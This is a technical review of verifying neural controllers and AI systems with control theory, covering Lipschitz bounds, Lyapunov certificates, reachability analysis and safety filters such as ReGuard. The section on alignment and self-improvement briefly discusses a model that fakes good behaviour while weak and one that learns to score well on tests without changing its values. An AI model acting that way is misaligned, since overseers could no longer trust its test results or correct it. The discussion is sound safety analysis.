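For two of the 12 benchmarks, no tool could verify the full version. In one, a spacecraft has to limit its speed as it approaches another. Simulations looked safe, but CORA's reachable set grew too large for a proof, and JuliaReach verified the benchmark only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. In the other, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps. CORA verified it after its developers shrank each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original region.

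Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it much faster to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary controller.

The results also depend on how the system is modeled. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails the specification.

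The controllers in the 2026 event had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. By comparison, GPT-2 XL's cache holds about 157 million numbers when its context window is full. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

### Lipschitz constants and small gains

A less detailed approach describes a whole network by a single number. A function f has *Lipschitz bound* K if

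‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

so that no difference between inputs becomes more than K times larger at the output. The smallest such K is the *Lipschitz constant*.

Control engineers would call K a gain, so the small-gain theorem applies to it. If a controller has gain K and the system it controls has gain g, a difference that travels once around the loop comes back at most gK times as large. When gK is below 1, the difference shrinks on each trip, and the sum of the original difference and all its returns is at most 1/(1 − gK) times the original. If gK is 0.8, this is a factor of five.

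For a plain relu network, the easiest bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the weight matrices' *spectral norms*, the largest factors by which they can stretch a vector. For example, f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) equals |x|, so its true constant is 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches differences by √2, and the second layer adds the two numbers, which can stretch differences by another √2, so the bound is 2. For ten copies of this network in a row, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

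LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes tighter bounds with a technique from robust control. When engineers can't model a component exactly, they often describe it with an inequality that its inputs and outputs must satisfy. For relu, if the input changes by d, the output changes by some p between 0 and d, so p(p − d) ≤ 0. This quadratic constraint holds for any starting input.

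In the example, let x change by d, and let the two relu terms change by p and q. The constraints are p(p − d) ≤ 0 and q(q + d) ≤ 0, and the output changes by p + q. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(p + q)² = d² − (p − q − d)² + 2p(p − d) + 2q(q + d).

The last three terms are never positive, so (p + q)² ≤ d². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact. The proof depends on multiplying both constraints by 2. LipSDP finds suitable multipliers for every neuron by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices.

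LipSDP is a clear case of transfer from control theory, and its guarantee is sound for the networks it covers. But the matrix in its semidefinite program has at least one row per neuron, and each step of a standard solver takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the matrix's size. GPT-2 XL applies 307,200 neurons of this general kind to every token. Constraints on single neurons also do not describe attention, because attention multiplies activations by one another.

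### Transformers with a bound built in

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to stay within a Lipschitz bound, rather than estimating the Lipschitz constant of a finished model. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so they first scaled down its query-key products and removed the usual steps that normalise activations.

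Adding each layer's result to the existing vector x was another problem, because it can double differences even if the layer's own operation never enlarges them. Over 48 layers, this would allow growth by a factor of about 280 trillion. Newhouse and colleagues therefore used a weighted average in a model with N layers, taking (N − 1)/N of the old vector and 1/N of the new result. They also limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

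The method worked well on small networks. In a comparison of two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, the one with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a published baseline, although the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

The bound worsened for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy here means how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct.

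| Model | Provable Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Spectral norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Spectral norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral norms up to 16, four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline raised the provable bound to 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large cannot rule out a large change in the output after an input change far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Layers with spectral norms of 1 do not increase the bound, but when the limit on the norms is higher, the layers' contributions multiply.

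The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the bound. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests the model operates far from the worst case, but one batch can't show what happens on other inputs. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter estimates from methods such as LipSDP to future work.

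Even the bound of 10 would be of limited use for controlling what a model writes. Newhouse and colleagues capped the size of each token's input vector at 1, so replacing one token can move the input by up to 2, and under the bound the scores for the next token could then move by up to 20. A gap of 20 between two scores makes one token about 485 million times as probable as the other, so the certificate doesn't rule out a single changed word altering the output completely. It would be more useful against tiny perturbations of the activations, but someone writing a malicious prompt is not limited to those.

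### Certificates for language models

SafeNLP is the closest to language of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe. It has two classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one that classifies medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The classifier that the tools verify has only about 4,000 weights. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and found the smallest box containing their vectors. The tools must prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

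The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, with proofs for 418 boxes and counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers all the variants the designers generated, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. A counterexample is just a point in the box, so it may not correspond to any real sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. This is a realistic use of current verifiers, but it leaves both the larger model and the model that produces the vectors unverified.

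Some researchers are now trying to verify language models. The competition report cites *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen. An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier can propagate through a network.

A bound on a single pass through the network would not account for the sampling of whole texts. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a method from software verification, to generated text. In the bounded form of this method, a program follows the possible continuations of a prompt up to a fixed length and computes the probability that they satisfy a logical formula. This accounts for the randomness of generation, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. If only ten tokens are eligible at each step, one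 prompt has 10²⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

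## Lyapunov functions as proofs of stability

Tools that follow a neural controller step by step lose precision over long runs, because every step adds error to the computed set of states. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem. It is a positive function V of the state that decreases along every trajectory towards the target, so checking one step from every state in a region can prove stability over all later steps. Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the method in his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion.

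### A system with one variable

Consider a state x that follows the rule

x → 0.5x + x²

and has 0 as its target. When x is small, the square hardly matters and x roughly halves at each step. When x is larger, the square takes over. Starting from 0.6, the system goes to 0.66, then 0.77, then 0.97, and keeps growing. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

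Let V = x². One step later V is x²(0.5 + x)², which is smaller than x² whenever 0.5 + x lies between −1 and 1. So V falls for every x between −1.5 and 0.5 except 0.

That doesn't prove that all those states converge. From −1.2 the system moves to 0.84, and V falls from 1.44 to 0.71. But 0.84 is outside the range where V falls, and x grows without limit from there. The proof needs a region that the system cannot leave. A *level set*, which contains every state with V below some number c, is such a region if V falls throughout it. The largest one here is x² < 0.25, so V proves convergence for x between −0.5 and 0.5.

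The true region of attraction is the set of points strictly between −1 and 0.5. From any x in that range, the next state is at least −0.0625 and less than 0.5, which puts it inside the certified interval. From −1 or 0.5, the system goes to 0.5 and stays there, and from anywhere further out it diverges. V = x² therefore misses a third of the region, because it is symmetric about 0 and the system is not. A badly chosen V can certify too small a region, but it cannot certify points outside the true one.

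A better V includes future states. Adding the square of the next state gives V = x² + (0.5x + x²)², whose level set V < 0.5 runs from about −0.69 to 0.5. Adding the squares of all future states gives a V that falls by exactly x² at each step and is finite only where the system converges, so its level sets grow to fill the whole region as the level rises. But computing that sum directly requires simulating every trajectory, which a certificate is supposed to make unnecessary.

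The method also works for the car with proportional and integral control. Let e be the speed error and y the gap between the accumulated error and the value it settles at. Then V = m·e² + q·y² falls at the rate 2(p + c)·e² for any mass m. V stops falling for an instant when e passes through zero, but a standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem covers that case.

### Learning without leaving the safe region

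Reinforcement learners improve by trial and error, but some errors can destroy a robot. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses the region of attraction to decide what a learner may try. The method starts with a safe controller, a Lyapunov function V and a statistical model of the dynamics with error bars. It finds a level set in which V falls for all dynamics within the error bars, and experiments only there. The new data shrink the error bars, which enlarges the level set. On a simulated pendulum with two state variables, the method improved a neural network controller without letting the pendulum fall. The guarantee holds with high probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right.

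Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned to constrained decision problems, with a limit d on the expected total cost of a run. They look for a function L of the state such that

cost(x) + expected L(next state) ≤ L(x) in every state, and L(start) ≤ d.

Adding up the inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L(start), and so at most d. Here L serves as a budget and doesn't show convergence to any target. It is useful because it replaces one limit on the whole run with a separate check in each state, which an algorithm can apply whenever it changes the policy. The construction starts with a policy that already meets the limit. If that policy's expected cost is 3 and the limit is 5, the method divides the remaining 2 among the states.

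In small problems with known probabilities, every policy the algorithm produces meets the limit, which a Lagrange multiplier doesn't guarantee. But Chow and colleagues' versions for larger problems use neural networks to approximate L, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation error. Safe RLHF and its successors use multipliers instead, probably in part because the Lyapunov methods need extra code.

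*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which adapts agents trained on recorded data, weakens the condition further. It treats the condition as a preference, giving a step that meets it e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a step that breaks it. It also requires only that its function never rise, which a trajectory could satisfy by staying at the same value forever.

### Networks that propose the certificate

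Theorems guarantee that a stable system has a suitable Lyapunov function V, but they mostly don't provide a way to find it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) calls constructing V automatically for general nonlinear systems an open question. Since the 1990s, engineers have had good methods for systems whose equations are polynomials. Neural networks aren't polynomials, so a system with a neural controller needs a different method.

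In neural Lyapunov control, one network is the controller and another computes the Lyapunov function V. Training penalises both networks at any sampled state where V fails to fall. A gradient search like the one used in adversarial training looks for further violations and adds them to the training data. When the search stops finding any, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the whole region by bounding the networks' outputs over boxes of states. The proof depends only on this final check, not on how V was found.

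Training from random weights often fails, so researchers usually start with a classical controller designed for a linear version of the system. The networks can also satisfy the condition trivially, by making V large almost everywhere so that the level set is tiny. To discourage this, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the loss that favours large regions.

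It is much easier for a controller to pass simulations than a formal check. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) stopped training early on two systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The controllers from every run passed the test on simulated trajectories, but none passed the gradient search for violations, and none of those for the cart passed the formal check.

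Each of the recent projects makes a different part of the process easier. Li and colleagues concentrate on where to sample. They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which is close to the idea of adding up all future squares. In continuous time, they train V towards

W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖state at time t‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral covers the whole future trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. The tanh function turns an infinite total into 1, so W is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. To avoid simulating whole trajectories, they simulate a short stretch and use the network's own estimate for the rest, much as dynamic programming does. The partly trained network then shows roughly where the region's edge is, and the sampler draws states from both sides of it. With random sampling instead, training failed every time on both the cart and the quadrotor.

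Shi and colleagues use the verifier's calculation during training. They lower a proven upper bound on the violation over each box of states, rather than removing violations at single states, and split the boxes where the bound is still too high. Wei and colleagues build networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound and use it to derive limits on the second and third derivatives. Those limits cap how far V can deviate from a simple approximation within a box, so the verifier can use fewer, larger boxes.

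Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, choose forms of V that are positive by construction, so they only need to check that V decreases over time. One is V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between μ > 0 and ν. Since G maps different states to different points, V is zero only at the target, x = 0.

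Most of these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because V's rate of fall approaches zero there and the bounds are too loose to prove that a number close to zero is negative. Li and colleagues therefore prove that the system enters a small level set around the target and stays in it, which is usually good enough for a drone.

### From two state variables to twelve

Wei and colleagues timed their verifier against dReal, a general solver for inequalities over real numbers that earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions relied on. These are the times for checking that V falls, using their smallest networks:

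| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | About 16 minutes, or over an hour in half the trials |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Abstract test system | 3 | 1.3 seconds | 107 seconds in one trial, over an hour in three |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds | Over 4 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes | Over 6 hours |
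| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Over 12 hours |

The method is faster than dReal, but the times in the table still rise steeply with the number of variables. The time increased 38-fold from four variables to six and 68-fold from six to eight, although the systems differ in other ways too. The networks for V had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons in all six cases.

Li and colleagues tried a wider range of systems but had to accept weaker checks for those with more state variables. They formally verified four systems with two state variables (an oscillator, a double integrator, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle) in three to four seconds each, while dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours. They report a speed-up of 40 to 10,000 times, though by their timings the low end is nearer 30. They took 21 hours to verify the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and dReal returned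 no answer for it. Wei and colleagues took 13 seconds, but on a much easier version in which the pole leans by at most 0.4 radians.

For systems with six variables, Li and colleagues relied on a gradient search that found no violations. They tested a planar vertical take-off aircraft, a ducted fan and the quadrotor in a vertical plane. They also proved, in 58 hours, that this quadrotor cannot leave one particular level set, which does not prove that it converges. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has 12 variables, over a million simulated flights converged, but longer searches still often found states where V rises.

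Shi and colleagues' largest test is again the quadrotor in a vertical plane. Verification took 49 seconds, down from 1.1 hours with the previous best method, and the certified region was 16 times larger. In a harder version, the controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings, and the proof must also cover its estimation errors. Verification time for this version fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the certified region was 164 times larger.

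Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested only systems with two variables, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, using networks of about 320 to 340 weights for V. Training and verification took a few minutes. On the pendulum, they certified stability over more than twice the area with the distance-preserving V as with a plain quadratic function, the classical choice. On the vehicle, after extending the checks beyond the training region, they certified 2.3 times as much area with the quadratic as with the best network.

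All these researchers acknowledge limits on system size. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave higher dimensions to future work. For six-variable systems, Li and colleagues can so far formally verify only that the state stays inside a set. They attribute this to the product of V's slope and the dynamics, which is hard to bound for the same reason that attention is. Wei and colleagues say that scaling to very high dimensions "remains a fundamental challenge". Their worst-case analysis shows that with n state variables, the number of boxes can grow like (1/δ)ⁿ for a tolerance δ. Bounds on second derivatives improve this to (1/δ)^(n/2). For the robot arm, making the check ten times finer could then require 10,000 times as many boxes instead of 100 million times as many, but the growth is still exponential in n.

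The proofs also require known dynamics. Wei and colleagues allow for an error in the equations if there is a reliable bound on it, and they stress that the guarantee is only as strong as that bound. The disturbances in their tests are small, with a force on the robot arm of at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5-gram object. In the verification competition's benchmark on Lyapunov stability, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's dynamics replaces its equations. A proof in that benchmark applies to the network, and extending it to the aircraft would require a bound on the difference between the two.

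### Alignment as something to stabilise

Some alignment researchers want to apply stability more broadly, to future models that may keep learning after release or help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each round could shift a model's values a little, and the shifts might add up.

Advocates of feedback control compare the problem to flying to Mars. Spacecraft measure and correct their deviations on the way, because even with the right launch angle, small errors from turbulence and uneven thrust would grow to millions of kilometres. By the same reasoning, they argue, developers should begin with a reasonably aligned model, test each new version, and correct it with further training, rather than rely entirely on giving the model exactly the right values before self-improvement starts. Developers should pause self-improvement while they test and correct, which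 would also remove the delays that make many physical systems hard to control.

A toy model helps to show how much of this is right. Let x be a model's distance from the intended values. Suppose that each round of self-improvement adds a drift b, and that corrective training removes half of the *measured* distance. If the tests read too low by s, then

x → x − 0.5(x − s) + b.

The distance between x and s + 2b halves in every round, wherever x starts, so V = (x − s − 2b)² is a valid Lyapunov function. The advocates are therefore right that feedback can make the exact starting point unimportant. But feedback does not remove any of the measurement error s, and V proves that x converges to the wrong value, s + 2b. If corrective training also teaches the model to do well on the tests without changing its values, s grows from round to round and the proof no longer applies.

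Critics of the comparison object that spacecraft engineers know the equations of motion and can measure position, while nobody has equations for self-improvement or a reliable measure of how far a model's values are from the intended ones. If such a measure existed, developers could train on it directly, without much control theory. Some also think drift is the wrong worry, because a model could have the wrong goals from the beginning and behave well only while it is too weak to gain from misbehaving. Tests would then show nothing to correct. Abilities may also appear suddenly, whereas simple controllers work best when a small change has a small effect.

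The comparison is a good argument for testing and correcting models repeatedly. But it doesn't include a Lyapunov function V or a rule for how the state changes, so there is no stability claim to prove yet.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does write down a rule. It represents alignment by one number τ between 0 and 1, which follows

dτ/dt = T·(1 − τ) − D·τ,

where T is the effort that people put into verification and D is the pressure to drift. The paper proves that τ settles at T/(T + D) if T and D are constant, decays exponentially towards zero if verification stops, and never leaves the range from 0 to 1. With three times as much verification as drift pressure, τ settles at 0.75. The squared distance from that level is a Lyapunov function, since it shrinks at the rate 2(T + D). This is a real stability proof, but for an equation that the paper assumes, and no experiment connects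 τ to a property of an actual model.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model revises its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, over as many as 20 cycles. "Self-improvement" here means that each cycle's results go into a new prompt. The weights don't change, so this is a mild version of the self-improvement that people worry about.

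The central measurement, the Goal Drift Index, compares the current answer with the first. It is a weighted average of changes in meaning (38%), in the distribution of recent answers (29%), in format (21%) and in vocabulary (12%). The process stops if the index goes above 0.44, a threshold set on 18 calibration tasks. It also stops if an answer breaks all its explicit constraints, if quality seems likely to fall back, or if quality stops changing. Average drift was 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Quality scores rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively. The truthfulness answers broke constraints 170 times, and just over half of these violations were fabrications.

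If the first answer is the target, the index would have to fall over time to act as V. It starts at zero, rises in the early cycles and then levels off, and straight lines fitted to the runs have an average slope of +0.05. The experiment has a boundary with a stopping rule, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't bring the model back. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the tasks without their safeguards, so it is unclear whether the safeguards kept drift low or whether it would have stayed low anyway. They also report two conflicting convergence rates, 91.5% and 27.5% of tasks. For both, "converged" means that the quality score stopped changing.

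The index also probably doesn't measure goals, since correcting a wrong answer counts as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point.

An appendix to *SAHOO* comes closer to a stability result. It assumes that the expected drift follows

next drift ≈ L·(present drift) + L·μ,

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L relates changes in quality to changes in drift. If L is below 1, drift settles at L·μ/(1 − L). With μ = 0.1, that is 0.1 for L = 0.5 but 0.9 for L = 0.9, about twice the threshold. As with the car under purely proportional control, a constant push leaves a permanent error. The squared distance from the final level would be a Lyapunov function for this recurrence, but Sahoo and colleagues assume the recurrence and do not estimate L from their data. They prove no Lyapunov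 condition for the language model itself.

| Case | State | Target | In place of V | Proof that it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a neural controller | Position, tilt and their rates of change | Hovering at a point | A trained network | Yes, for known equations |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | One number for alignment | The balance of verification and drift | Squared distance from the balance | Yes, for an assumed equation |
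| Sahoo and colleagues | The current prompt and answer | The first answer | Goal Drift Index | No, and it rises at first |
| Feedback on successive models | Weights, code and training data | The intended values | Test scores, for want of anything better | No |

Lyapunov's theorem still applies to a system that rewrites its own training procedure, because the procedure can be treated as part of the state. The obstacles to a proof are that the state then has billions of variables, nobody can bound the error in a model of its dynamics, and there is no agreed Lyapunov function V. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies ideas from cybernetics to AI agents, includes among its open problems criteria for the convergence of recursive self-modification and limits on revision that would prevent runaway drift in an agent's objectives.

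## Reachability analysis as a guardrail for agents and text

A Lyapunov function proves that a system returns to a target, but many safety problems have only outcomes to avoid. A shopping agent must not overspend, and a chatbot must not abuse its users. In *backward reachability*, engineers define the set of failure states, then work backwards in time to find every earlier state from which failure is already unavoidable.

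### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and heading towards it at v metres per second. Each second the driver either keeps the same speed or brakes, which reduces the speed by 1 m/s before the car moves. From 5 metres away at 3 m/s, a driver who brakes immediately moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops with 2 metres to spare. At 4 m/s the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop, so from 5 metres away it will crash whatever the driver does.

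The failure set contains every state with d below 0. A car at 0 metres and 2 m/s will enter it even if the driver brakes. Braking from 2 metres and 3 m/s leads to 0 metres and 2 m/s, and braking from 5 metres and 4 m/s leads to 2 metres and 3 m/s. Continuing backwards gives the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all states that lead to failure whatever the driver does. Here it contains every state with d below v(v − 1)/2, and the safe set is everything else.

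The *safety value function* V gives the smallest margin from failure that the best possible actions can maintain. If ℓ(x) is the margin in state x, f the dynamics and u the action, then

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

This is Bellman's equation, except that it keeps only the smallest margin over time instead of adding up rewards, because a large margin later doesn't undo a crash. For the car, ℓ is d, so from 5 metres away V is 2 at 3 m/s and −1 at 4 m/s. The tube is the set of states where V is negative.

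In continuous time, V solves a partial differential equation of a type named after Hamilton and Jacobi, which is why engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, give a general form in which an opponent also picks a disturbance w, as in H-infinity control:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u, min over w, of ∇V·f(x, u, w)} = 0.

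A *least-restrictive filter* uses V to check the actions of any driver, human or machine. It allows a proposed action if V would be at least zero in the next state, and otherwise substitutes the action that makes V largest. Suppose the driver heads for the wall at a steady 2 m/s from 5 metres away. The filter does not intervene at 5 or 3 metres, but it brakes at 1 metre, and the car stops touching the wall. If V is exact and the dynamics are right, a car that starts in the safe set cannot crash, whatever the driver does. A small error in V would break that guarantee, so designers often make the filter intervene when V falls below a small positive threshold instead. Filters based on barrier functions usually act earlier and correct the action more gradually.

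A check that looks only one step ahead can't replace reachability analysis, because it can allow an action that makes a later failure unavoidable. If a car is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 m/s, the check would let the driver keep going for another second because the car wouldn't hit the wall in that time. But the car would then be 2 metres from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s, and unable to stop in time.

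### From exact solutions to estimates

Engineers traditionally compute V at the points of a grid, which is practical for only a few state variables. One robot controller from 2025 compresses its camera images into 544 numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each number would have 10¹⁰⁸⁸ points.

Neural networks can represent V without a grid. The simplest method trains the network to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation at randomly sampled states. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain that this often fails to converge to the correct V. One reason is that the equation has many solutions. Any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it, because the minimum of ℓ and that constant is always the constant. A network that initially underestimates V can therefore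 keep underestimating it.

The usual remedy, which dates from 2019, is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

This equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess, so researchers could use standard reinforcement learning algorithms. But it also gives the present margin some weight even when a crash is certain. A car 9 metres away at 5 m/s will crash, since it needs 10 metres to stop. Its discounted value is correctly negative (−0.80) with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.9 it is +0.86, and a filter would treat the car as safe.

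More seriously, the proof of safety is lost, because a network that fits the equation at every sampled state can still be wrong between those states. Yang and colleagues point out that the network's "safe" region may contain states that already violate the constraint, or states from which the system later leaves the region.

Researchers have recovered proofs in small cases. Solanki and colleagues show that if a network violates the equation by at most ε₂ at every state and time, and is off by at most ε₁ at the final time T, then its value at time t is within ε₁ + ε₂·(T − t) of the true value. They checked these limits with dReal, the solver used in early work on neural Lyapunov functions. Their example has two state variables, position and velocity, and a network of 16 neurons. Proving a total error of at most 0.3 took 23 minutes, and proving 0.243 took 92 minutes. Further training could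 not reduce the error below about 0.22. The function that defines the starting region has a minimum of only −0.5, so even the best bound is loose.

For larger systems, Yang and colleagues prove a weaker result, that every state in V's safe region satisfies the constraint and that a particular controller keeps the system inside the region. This guarantees safety without showing that V is accurate, but the region may be much smaller than the true safe set, and training towards a proof can shrink it to nothing. They obtained verified value functions for nine tasks with two to six state variables, using networks with two layers of 32 neurons. Where the dynamics or constraints were nonlinear, they verified networks trained to imitate them, so the proof covers those networks and not the real system, as with the drone in the verification competition.

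For systems with random disturbances, *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds. Its higher-dimensional experiments use a smoothed function that doesn't meet the conditions for certification.

### Safety filters that work from images

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a *latent safety filter* for such cases in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a vector and predicts how each action will change that vector. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning then estimates V inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to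 cause more real spills to learn.

The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solution could also be computed. The grid solution identified 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would stay safe. A filter that saw only images and the car's heading kept the car safe from 240 of them, slightly fewer than the 246 for a learned filter that saw the true state. But when the training data contained no right turns, the image-based filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

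In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one run, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't recognise a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. A real arm then had to pick up an open bag of sweets. With a controller that had learned from unsafe demonstrations, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the runs. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed V would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

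*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a world model can learn to predict its own next vector well while discarding information that matters for safety. No value function computed from that vector can recover the lost information.

Later filters cover more situations but still fail often. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts constraints in words, such as avoiding the milk box. When a simulated arm placed a block among obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but it also reduced successful runs from 100% to 40%. They also tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell from images that the robot had broken a constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall but detected only 56.4% of the failures. The failure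 set is therefore still hard to obtain from a description in words, even for a constraint as simple as not disturbing an object.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained filters that work on several two-armed robots. Collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on robots in the training set, and to 49.8% on robots outside it. Task success also fell in both cases. *CrossSafe* uses γ = 0.9 with 25 steps per second, so a collision one second away has only about 7% of the weight in V. This may explain some of the remaining collisions.

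A latent filter has also run on a real humanoid robot, in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026). Other work tries to make filters handle errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis when the world model's predictions are wrong, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adds a statistical method that adjusts to observed errors. Such methods can provide a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, which is weaker than the original theorem's guarantee.

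### ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models block requests or answers that they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not always safe. If a language model is steering a car toward an obstacle and refuses to answer, the car still hits it. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns how to recover as well as when to intervene.

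ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. It takes a text description of the situation as input, but its failure margin ℓ comes from a simulator and measures a concrete quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. Training treats the model's score for each token as the value of choosing that token, and uses the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. When ReGuard supervises an agent, it allows a proposed action if the action's value is positive and otherwise substitutes its own. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can supervise different models.

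The main test is a simulated car that moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles. At each step the model chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car also has to reach the far end of the course, so training used a version of the equation that counts a run as a success if the car gets there before any crash. These are the results when each system steered the car by itself:

| System | Reached the end | Crashed or left the road |
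|---|---|---|
| Learned filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

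ReGuard trained on this course for 66 hours and the last five models did not train on it at all, so its lead over them is little evidence of the value of reachability analysis. The two trained language models are better comparisons. Training one to copy the true-state filter worked slightly better than ReGuard's own training, but it requires first solving the reachability problem with full information. Training the other on a language model's judgements, without that information, raised success to only 44.4%.

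ReGuard was less good at judging which actions to block. When an action led to failure even with ReGuard steering afterwards, ReGuard had flagged the action only 56% of the time. Pandya and colleagues explain that its value function overestimates its ability to recover. V describes what the best possible driver could do from each state, and ReGuard falls short of that. For a guardrail, missing a dangerous action is worse than blocking a safe one. GPT-5 caught 92% of the dangerous actions but approved only 2% of the safe ones.

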